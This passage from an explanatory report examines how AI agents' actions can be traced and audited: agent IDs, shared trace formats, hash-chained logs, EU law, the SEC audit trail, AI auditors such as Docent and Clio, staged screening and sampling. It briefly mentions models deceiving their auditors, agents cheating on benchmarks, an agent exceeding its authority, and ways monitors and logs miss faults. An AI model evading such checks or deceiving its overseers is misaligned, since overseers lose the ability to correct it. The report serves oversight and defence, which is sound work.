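Step 4 in the table is useful only if somebody can connect D-88's work to the bank's. The document company has its own trace of what D-88 did, but the passport may be one scan among thousands in it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would make the connection possible, much as traffic safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons.

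One of these systems is *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. Number plates do this for cars. Everyone can see a plate, but only some people may look up the owner's name in the registry, and Chan and colleagues think agents could work the same way. Another is the *agent ID*, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own history, tools and memory. Two copies of the same agent can have different users and do different things, so an identifier for the product alone would not be enough.

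Existing tools do part of this job. An agent that logs in to a customer's bank account can be traced to that customer. Many services use OAuth tokens, digital passes that let a program act on someone's account. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token belongs to one service. It can't link what an agent does at the bank with what it does at a travel site, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses are no substitute, because they change and people share them.

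To link the two companies' records, A-0417 at the bank could send D-88 the passport scan, the run number R-58213, its own identifier, and a statement, digitally signed by the bank, that it may request text extraction for this run until 10:50. The signature is a code that only the bank can produce and anyone can check. D-88's software checks the signature, extracts the text, and enters the run number in its own log with A-0417 as the parent. If D-88 starts a helper agent, it passes on the same run number and names itself as the helper's parent. An investigator who later obtains both companies' logs can collect every entry marked R-58213 and rebuild the tree of agents from the parent fields. If any company along the way drops the run number, the investigator can't use it to trace that branch further.

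Whether anyone can require this depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers. Within one organisation, management can order every agent to carry an identifier. Where several organisations have agreed on common rules, as the bank and the document company might in their contract, each depends on the others to follow them. In open environments such as the public internet, no central authority sets the rules. Reid and colleagues count standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

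#### What an agent registry would hold

An outsider can use an identifier only if there is somewhere to look it up. Chan and colleagues (2025) leave the registry as an open question, but most of its contents can be inferred from the agent card. An entry would give the identifier, the legal party responsible, the deployer, the model and its version, and the agent's tools and authority. It would also need any certificates auditors have issued for the agent, a contact for reporting incidents, and a status that can be changed to "revoked". The registry might show the certificates and status to the bank's business partners but release the responsible person's name only to a court or regulator with grounds to ask for it.

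One practical difficulty with a registry of individual agents is its size. If each of the bank's 10,000 daily applications gets its own agent, that bank alone would add millions of entries a year. It would be more manageable to register the deployment once and let the bank number its own agents, as manufacturers do with serial numbers.

Registries and certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Attackers can also steal identifiers or use them to pick out agents with valuable access. And a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer is unlikely to register it.

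*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace some unregistered agents to their owners. An investigating authority shows the agent a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, during an interaction. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the owner. In tests on real agents, canaries made of distinctive wording worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. When people did try, canaries based on a text's meaning still worked after paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. The method needs a supplier that keeps searchable records and cooperates, so it doesn't help with an agent that a fraudster runs on a home computer.

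### Shared formats in 2026

A search for every run with a name mismatch works only if all the traces use the same field names. If the bank's software records the model under "model_id" and the document company's records it under "engine", someone has to match up the field names before anyone can search both. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for agent traces that covers at least the model, the tools and the data, with privacy protections designed in from the start.

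The most developed candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common names for the data that software logs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a reference to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each model call, to be named after the operation and the requested model. Companion documents cover agents and their tools.

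The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the revisions up to May 2026, including one that replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name" and later ones that added details of tool calls and conventions for the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development" and tells makers of existing software to keep producing the old version by default. Two programs that follow the conventions can therefore produce traces with different field names. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved this work to its own repository in June 2026. It had made no official release there by 21 August.

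Engineers designed these conventions to find out why software is slow, expensive or broken. The revisions that Greptime lists cover subjects such as models, tools and token counts, but none concerns whose authority an agent acts under. In the bank's trace, OpenTelemetry's fields would cover most of the second table but little of the header, where the ombudsman found the breach.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on that other half. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. OAuth could specify what A-0417 is allowed to do. SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, could establish that a request really comes from A-0417. SCIM, another standard, could cancel the agent's identity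 when the bank retires it. The paper asks for advice on much of the rest, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, how a company can link an agent's action to the person who authorised it, and how it can make sure that agents log their actions and intent in a way that others can verify.

Public comment closed on 2 April 2026, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who co-wrote the NIST paper, is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026. NIST plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples. The first version would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources. In Reid and colleagues' terms, NIST has started with the tier where identification is easiest.

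### Tamper-evident logs

The bank keeps the trace, so it could alter it even if the trace is in a shared format. After a complaint, the bank would have a motive to change the reason at step 36 from "identity mismatch" to "low income", a reason the agent was allowed to use. Engineers have long had a remedy for this kind of tampering. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, attributes it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

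The remedy uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can find a second text that produces the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is the code stored with it, and H is the hash function. To check the log, a program starts from the first entry, recomputes each code and compares it with the stored one. If the bank changes e_36, the recomputed h_36 no longer matches. If the bank also replaces h_36, the mismatch moves to h_37, because h_37 was computed from the old h_36. To hide the edit, the bank has to recompute every code from h_36 to the end of the log.

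A computer can do that in moments, so the chain protects nobody while the bank holds the only copy. The bank would have to send the latest code to an independent party at regular intervals, such as every evening. A rewritten log would then end in a different code from the one that party holds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs each tool call an agent makes, works similarly. Each row of its log stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own, and operators can deposit the latest hash in outside storage that doesn't allow changes. Without such a deposit, a rewrite of the whole table would go unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs that only allow additions, since outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

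Later designs make the chain easier for outsiders to use. A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until one code stands for the whole log. The bank can prove that an entry belongs to a log of 400,000 by supplying the entry and only about 19 codes. The applicant could check that the record of her rejection was the original without seeing anyone else's file. Browser security already relies on Merkle trees at internet scale, in the public logs of website certificates known as Certificate Transparency.

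*aiAuthZ* reconciles permanent records with a person's right to have data deleted by storing sensitive content in encrypted form and chaining only a digest of it. When the retention period ends, the software deletes the encrypted content but keeps the row. Nobody can then recover passport details, for example, but an auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that a decision took place and what the outcome was.

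#### What the chain cannot show

A hash chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was correct. If D-88 misread a surname at step 4, the chain would preserve the misreading.

It also cannot show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that compares two versions of the same day at the bank. In one, the agent did only what its log contains. In the other, it also emailed the applicant's payslip to a stranger, and the software never logged the email. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and codes, so an auditor cannot tell from the log which day took place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another prototype, explicitly lists completeness as something it does not try to achieve.

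The proof implies that a violation is easier to establish than compliance. An auditor can show that an agent broke the rules from one authentic entry, such as step 36, if they have a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do. To show that the agent never broke the rules, they need independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

Some evidence suggests that independent records make a large difference. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in agents' logs. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The sample is small and the researchers chose the tampering themselves, but the hash chain's failure follows from the proof and would hold for any number of omissions.

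The tool companies' logs that Chan and colleagues described in 2024 could serve as such outside records. If the bank's traces for one day contain 9,988 queries to the address register and the register's own log contains 10,000, 12 queries are missing from the bank's side and someone should ask why. The comparison depends on identifiers that show which queries came from the bank's agents. It also covers only actions that reach another organisation, so nobody outside could notice a missing entry for a file the agent opened on the bank's own servers.

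Most of these recorders are recent prototypes. *Agent Flight Recorder* criticises a draft format for chained agent logs at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, for lacking any evaluation.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems would cover the bank's agents if they judge creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The Act sets no minimum contents for records of credit decisions, though it does for remote biometric identification, where records must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

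Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. For the bank, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

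The provisions give an outsider some of what the bank's sample trace contains. They require someone to create a log and keep it long enough for most people to complain about a letter they have just received. But six months is short for the harms that concerned Chan and colleagues, such as a bias that becomes visible only after years of decisions. The three articles don't require a common format, an identifier for each agent, or protection against later edits.

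The words "under their control" create another gap. D-88's log belongs to the document company, which may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the bank's system, so the bank would need a contract to be sure of getting it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assigns duties to clearly defined roles, while many parties share in building and running an agent.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

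Financial regulators have already tried to record in one place the actions of machines that work faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US futures regulator published a joint reconstruction of the events on 30 September, nearly five months later.

The SEC had several sources of trading data, but combining them was slow and prone to error, according to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Two sources could be joined only if they shared "key fields", such as a common order number, and some did not. One older system, which regulators still use, contains only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he means to cancel. A log of only an agent's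 successful actions would similarly omit the agent's failed attempts.

The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted the rule in 2012. It approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail follows each order in US shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives or creates it. It records each time someone passes on, changes, cancels or executes the order. Every firm that handles an order reports its part under its own order number. The central system links these numbers in a "daisy chain" and gives the whole sequence one identifier. The same method would join the bank's trace to the document company's. It works for the audit trail because every exchange and broker must report in a prescribed format.

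The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the trail took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, roughly 1.5 million times the invented bank's 400,000 steps. The SEC had expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million. After cost cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or about a dollar per million events at 2024 volumes. Each of an agent's steps would probably cost more to record, since a market order has a few standard fields, while an agent may read a six-page document in one step.

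Funding has been one source of conflict. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an order on how to fund the trail. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new arrangement, which splits the fees equally three ways between buyers' brokers, sellers' brokers, and the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies. Market participants challenged it within days. The trail's operators may bill brokers under the new arrangement only until the end of March 2028.

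The other conflict is over privacy. The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers into one government-accessible database. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it ended the collection of customer information and let the exchanges delete what they already held. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they must ask the brokers who the customer is. After 16 years, the trail resembles the number-plate arrangement that Chan and colleagues suggest for agents, which keeps records of actions separate from names.

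Even this version may not last. A lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail. In April 2026 the SEC opened a comprehensive review, in which it is considering, among other questions, whether to replace the trail. The public comment period closed on 22 June 2026. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, objects to the privacy risks, the cost overruns and the way the exchanges govern the system. It wants the SEC to take direct control of the trail and fund it from the SEC's own budget.

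## The case for having AI systems read the records

Better records don't reduce the amount of reading. Even if the invented bank logged all 400,000 of its daily steps in a shared format and protected them against tampering, it would still need 208 people to read them. Some researchers would give most of that reading to AI auditors, models that read another system's traces and report on them. People would then spend their time on what the auditors find.

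### Turning computing power into understanding

Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the research lab Transluce, makes the argument in *Oversight assistants* (2026). People currently oversee AI mostly by hand. They label good and bad outputs during training and run tests afterwards, sometimes with a chatbot's help. This can't keep up, because agents produce ever more text and their mistakes get harder to spot, while the time people have to read hardly changes. Computing power does grow along with AI, so Steinhardt wants to use it to train assistants whose only job is to help people understand other AI systems.

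Steinhardt doubts that ordinary chatbots are good enough for this work. A general-purpose model will outperform human overseers only once general-purpose AI outperforms people, which he considers too late. Some models are also better at doing a task than at helping a person check it. A specialised assistant needs to excel at only one thing. His evidence is a project in which researchers trained a small model to describe what makes individual neurons in a language model fire. It did this better than GPT-4, which was probably about ten times its size. The researchers could score each description automatically by using it to predict when the neuron would fire and comparing the prediction with what the neuron did.

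The argument assumes that finding a problem takes much more work than confirming it. At the bank, an AI auditor might have to go through 10,000 applications to find one where the agent broke the identity rule. Once the auditor points to the passport, the payslip and step 36, a clerk can confirm the breach in a minute. Developers can also use this difference to train auditors, by letting them search for problems and rewarding the findings that are confirmed.

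Some faults don't fit this pattern, because experts can't recognise them even when someone points them out. A commenter on the essay gave the example of cheating sophisticated enough to fool expert programmers, and asked what happens if models learn to deceive their auditors. Steinhardt hopes that complicated properties will break down into simpler ones that people can verify. The assumption also applies only to faults that an auditor reports. To confirm a report of "no breaches today", a clerk would have to read the whole day's log rather than a few cited steps.

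Steinhardt would judge an assistant by whether a person who has used it can then accurately answer probing questions about the system. For example, the bank could ask a manager how many of last week's rejections were based on a surname mismatch and how many of those a member of staff had seen, then check the answers against the log.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Sarah Schwettmann, also of Transluce, argued for specialised oversight agents in a 2025 talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Srikumar and Nguyen think AI will be more effective than people at flagging problems in real time on a large scale. They report that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring the agents that write code and act on its internal systems. UK AISI, the government institute behind Stein's study of agents' tools, came to this view by testing models. A pass rate doesn't show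 whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because a bug in the test stopped it, so the institute increasingly analyses transcripts as well.

### Reading one long trace

One run can be too long for anyone to read. In a test of whether agents can do AI research, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a brief. It made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89% of them in work it had delegated. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, one person would need about 680 hours to read it all.

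Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, used this run to demonstrate a tool for such traces. It works in roughly this order:

1. The software places the run on a single timeline, with one numbered turn for each output of the agent.
2. Ordinary code extracts what the log states outright, such as token use, messages from the human operator, and the moments when the software compressed earlier text to save space.
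3. A language model divides the run into phases and labels each one, choosing from a list of activities that the analysts wrote beforehand.
4. The report shows these layers together, and a reviewer can follow any label back to the turns it came from.

The timeline showed that the agent spent its effort on operational work and producing the manuscript. Pilditch and colleagues found little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses, which good research arguably needs. A reader of the finished paper might have sensed something was missing, but could not have seen how the agent divided its time.

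Pilditch and colleagues fix the list of labels in advance and record the settings because analysts could otherwise keep changing the model or its instructions until they got a finding they liked. Users can also check how often the answers agree when one model repeats its judgments or several models judge separately, though consistent labels can still be wrong. One of the tool's labels classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. The researchers warn that tools of this kind could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

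Citations are the main protection against that. Suppose an AI auditor reads the married applicant's trace and reports that the agent had no authority to reject her, citing steps 31 and 36. At 15 seconds a step, a clerk can check those two steps in half a minute, while reading all 40 would take ten minutes. But if the auditor had missed the breach, its report would have no citation for it, and the clerk would have to read through the trace to find it.

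### Reading thousands of traces

Docent, Transluce's best-known tool, began as a way to search long transcripts and now handles whole collections of them. An early demonstration, *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, used InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Docent found that GPT-4o kept trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The original score had understated the model's ability, which nobody could have known from the score alone.

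A current Docent investigation runs as a series of steps that its user can inspect. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query step first selects records with a database command, which gives the same result each time. A reading step then calls a language model once for each selected transcript, with the same instructions. Another query gathers the answers so that a final reading step can sort them into groups. If the bank had 1,000 proposed rejections in a day, Docent could make 1,000 calls asking whether the agent had decided something that the rules reserve for staff, and one more call to group the breaches by cause.

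A coding agent that analyses traces may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading account, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) points out that none of this shows in the final output. Docent therefore lets a person read and approve the analysis plan before any model runs. In the demonstration, the user selected 200 successful runs from SWE-rebench, a software engineering benchmark, and had GPT-5.5 score each for signs of cheating. Transluce says it found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

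A Docent report cites the runs behind each claim, but Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that each step can cite only the material that went directly into it. The step that groups the bank's 1,000 answers receives the answers but not the traces, so its citations lead to another model's summaries. To reach the passport and payslip, a reviewer has to go back through the plan. In a funding appeal, Transluce claimed that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. That suggests specialists find it useful, though most of the organisations Transluce names build or test AI, and few resemble a bank's complaints department.

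#### Cheap checks first

Sending every trace to a capable model is expensive, and sending every doubtful one to a person is more so. Staged screening reduces both costs by running a cheap check on everything and a costly check only on what the cheap one flags. The average cost per case is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, f is the share of cases it flags, and c₂ is the cost of the thorough check. Suppose that the thorough check costs 25% as much as running the agent, the cheap one costs 0.5%, and the cheap one flags 2% of cases. The total comes to 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1% of the cost of running the agent. Without the cheap check, it would be 25%.

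Anthropic made a saving of about this size on a safeguard that stops people from tricking Claude into helping with dangerous requests, especially those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version ran separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on all of Claude's inputs and outputs. This raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1% to computing costs.

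In the new version, a small program called a probe reads the numbers that Claude computes internally while it processes a conversation. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. If the probe flags a conversation, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. False alarms from the probe are tolerable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic calculated the 1% compute overhead separately, for traffic to another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

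In related research, Anthropic tested a check that reused the model's computations and added only one layer's worth of new ones. It detected harmful content slightly better than a separate classifier that had an overhead of about 25%. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt to the check might evade it more often than the test prompts did.

These results show that screening everything can take little compute, but the bank could not simply copy the method. A company that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to the model's internal computations, so it would need another low-compute check, such as a small model or a set of written rules. Anthropic's classifiers also look for dangerous content, and a wrongly rejected application contains none. The fault may be visible only to someone who compares two documents with the bank's rules.

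The quick check also limits what the whole system can find. If it flags 90% of faulty cases and the thorough check recognises 90% of those, the two together catch 81%, and improving the thorough check can never raise the total above 90%. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the practices of evaluators at UK AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others, describes a quick check that missed cases. The researchers suspected that models were scoring badly on hacking tests because they refused to carry out certain steps. A search of 1,247 transcripts for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few cases. When the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals that contained none of those words, and concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner.

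#### A list short enough for people to read

The flagged cases still have to reach a person in a sensible order. Dubois and colleagues suggest identifying hard-to-classify cases by asking the model for its confidence or comparing several models' answers. The bank could rank its cases by both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. The reviewer would then see an apparent breach behind a rejection letter before a missing timestamp in an acceptance.

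Someone also has to write down what counts as a fault. Transluce's essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes how evaluators give an AI judge a rubric that defines the behaviour as objectively as possible. It recommends basing the rubric on concrete examples, which reveal exceptions nobody would have thought of. A bank that wrote "identity doubts must go to staff" might discover from the traces that some agents had corrected an obvious typing error in a surname and continued. The bank would then have to decide whether that was a breach.

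If the list of flagged cases is too long, staff may miss the important ones. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that this happened in computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss those that matter. They cite a figure that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. If a check wrongly flagged 2% of the bank's sound applications, staff would face about 200 false alarms a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy four people full-time. Reviewers would need knowledge of lending as well as practice in handling alerts to decide whether a rejection was defensible or discriminatory.

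Anthropic's internal monitoring, which sends about 50 transcripts a week to a person, is an extreme case of staged screening. How well those transcripts are chosen depends on how accurate AI auditors are, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Describing a whole population

An auditor that looks for breaches finds only the kinds someone thought to describe. A company may also want to know what its systems are used for in general, without listing suspicions in advance or having staff read private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential system that Anthropic built to learn this from chats with Claude.

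Suppose a user asks for a caption for a social media video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio first extracts *facets*, or attributes of the conversation. Ordinary code counts the turns, and a language model summarizes the request in one sentence.

Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. In symbols, it looks for groups that make

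Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

small, where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the group to which i belongs. A large sample can produce thousands of groups.

Next, a model reads a sample of summaries from each group and names the group. The caption request ends up in the group "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Because nobody can take in thousands of names, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy of broader categories. At the top level, the caption request belongs to a broad category about digital marketing. An analyst can start from a map of a few dozen such categories and zoom in, or colour the map by another facet, such as language.

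#### How Clio protects individuals

About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Clio has four layers of protection against revealing it. The model that summarizes the conversations has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. The model that names the groups has the same instructions as the first. Finally, another model reads the names and descriptions and removes any that still reveal something private.

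To test this, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score the text from a sample of 5,000 conversations for privacy at different stages. After the summary stage, about 1.5% still contained private information, and the scorer found none in the final descriptions. The scorer had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. This is good evidence that the layers work on ordinary chats, but it isn't a mathematical guarantee, and the researchers don't claim one.

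A minimum group size protects a user only if the rest of the group is made up of other real people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. Someone who could create 49 suitable chats from enough accounts might then get a description of just one person.

#### How well Clio describes what is there

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 topics in known proportions, and checked whether Clio could recover those proportions. Clio assigned 94% of the chats to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of chats, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, both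 because it made the summaries vaguer and because Claude had written the artificial chats. This weakness matters for oversight because overseers most need the system to work on harmful material.

People also checked real output and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. When they reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups, they found that about 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some requests. This weakness matters for agents because their traces are long and often cover several tasks.

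The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for processing 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, assuming 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, the bank could describe its 10,000 daily applications for about $5, although traces with scanned documents would be longer and cost more.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for abuse. Clio found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which the company removed. Anthropic also compared Clio's scores for how concerning conversations were with the results of its safety classifiers. The classifiers had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and missing translations of explicit material. For this work Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections,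 the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio cannot show that a behaviour is absent, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviours. At the bank, such a system might reveal a group of several hundred rejections involving changed surnames, without naming anyone. If one applicant's passport had gone to a stranger, the system would leave out her case because it fell below the minimum group size.

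#### After Clio

The published Clio results cover consumer chats and leave out business customers, who run many of the agents that write code and process applications. The results also don't show what people did with the answers.

Anthropic plans to publish more detailed and more frequent figures through its Economic Index, which reports on how people use AI and how it affects their work. Its in-house institute's agenda also mentions new software for observing activity on the company's platform and tools for large-scale surveys. The agenda doesn't name a replacement for Clio, and people outside the company would still depend on what Anthropic chooses to release.

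Other developers have applied the idea of describing a population to agents' traces, as in Docent's search-and-group procedure. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the data company Scale AI that also tests each pattern. Agents called scouts read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Other agents, called investigators, each check one hypothesis against every trace and report it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A coordinating agent reports only the confirmed findings, with the number of traces in which each appears and references to those traces.

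One finding was about agents that used the programming language Python to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 Python runs that gave a wrong answer, the program ran without an error message but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Someone who read three of those traces might have noticed the problem but would not have known that it was typical.

At the bank, a scout might read 50 rejections and suspect that recent marriages explain many of them. An investigator would then look for differing surnames in all the month's rejections, count how many the bank later reversed, and list the run numbers. A manager could check the count with an ordinary search. The report would identify individual cases, so it would be better suited to a bank examining its own agents than to publication.

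Manglik and colleagues tested their system by asking experts to improve an agent's supporting software with the help of its reports. The agent's success rate rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points when experts used reports from the best alternative system. This is better evidence than a model's opinion that a report reads well, because the improvement shows that the findings were useful. But the experts were helping agents succeed at benchmark tasks, which is a different job from finding harm to an applicant, where success may be much harder to score.

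### Reading a random sample

A bank that distrusts AI auditors can simply have people read a random sample of applications thoroughly instead. From the results, the bank can make a definite statement about the applications that nobody read.

Suppose that a share p of all applications is faulty. One randomly chosen application is sound with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n contains no fault at all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If many applications were faulty, a completely clean sample would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

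(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If staff read 300 applications and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is still about 1%. At 10,000 applications a day, that means up to about 100 faulty ones every day. The true number may well be lower, even zero, but staff can't tell from the sample.

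| Clean sample | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty applications a day that it still allows | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 5,000 hours |

Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much reading. The last row would require staff to read everything for three days, or to sample over a longer period and assume that the fault rate stayed the same. A new model version or new instructions would undermine that assumption.

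The bound also assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 80% of faults, the formula becomes 3/(0.8 × n), and finding no faults in 300 applications gives an upper bound of about 125 faulty applications a day.

Sampling works well for common faults. If the surname problem affected 2% of applications, a sample of 300 would contain about six cases, and the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.2%. The bank would learn of the problem on the first day and could estimate its size without an AI auditor.

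The strongest argument for having AI systems read every record is that samples can miss rare, serious faults for weeks. Suppose that once a day a bank's agent emails an applicant's passport to a stranger. A daily sample of 300 traces has a 3% chance of including that day's case, and there is a 40% chance that a whole month of samples will miss every one. On average, the bank would find its first case after 33 days, when 33 passports had already been sent to strangers. Even a mediocre AI auditor that read every trace but caught only half of these emails would find the first one on the second day, on average.

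It does not hold for an auditor with a blind spot. If the auditor treats every outgoing email as routine, it will miss the passport emails every day, however many traces it reads. A random sample has no such pattern in what it leaves out, which makes it a good check on the auditor. The bank could draw its random sample of 300 only from the applications the auditor had passed. If the auditor had flagged 200 of the day's applications and the 300 turned out clean, at most about 98 of the other 9,800 would be faulty, at the same 95% level. Any fault in the sample would be one the auditor had missed, and staff could add it to the rubric.

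Dubois and colleagues recommend combining random samples with targeted ones. They suggest reading extra cases from small but important groups, as well as runs that hit an error, came close to a limit, or succeeded suspiciously quickly. If 200 of the bank's 10,000 daily applications involve foreign passports, a simple random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are clean, the fault rate in that group could be as high as 39% (the 3/n approximation is too rough for so small a sample). Reading 100 of the 200 and finding no faults would lower that bound to 3% or less.

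Targeting helps only when the bank has some idea where the serious faults occur. It can search every trace for emails with attachments to unknown addresses. That fault is easy to describe, so ordinary code could do the search without a language model. But even a perfect search finds the email only after the agent has sent it. To keep the passport from leaving, the bank would have to check the email before it goes out or take away the agent's ability to send it.

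## The case for checking results or delegating less

Software that checks outgoing emails would protect an applicant's passport without anyone reading a trace, and so would giving the agent no email tool. Some people think most oversight should work like this. Some of them would check what agents produce and worry less about how, and others would not give agents work that people can't follow.

### Organisations that nobody fully understands

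People who favour checking results point out that institutions have never needed one person to understand every step. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the engineer Eric Drexler notes that spacecraft reach the Moon although nobody understands everything that goes into them. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and separate units carry out tasks, each with a set scope and budget. Others monitor the results, and the organisation revises its plans.

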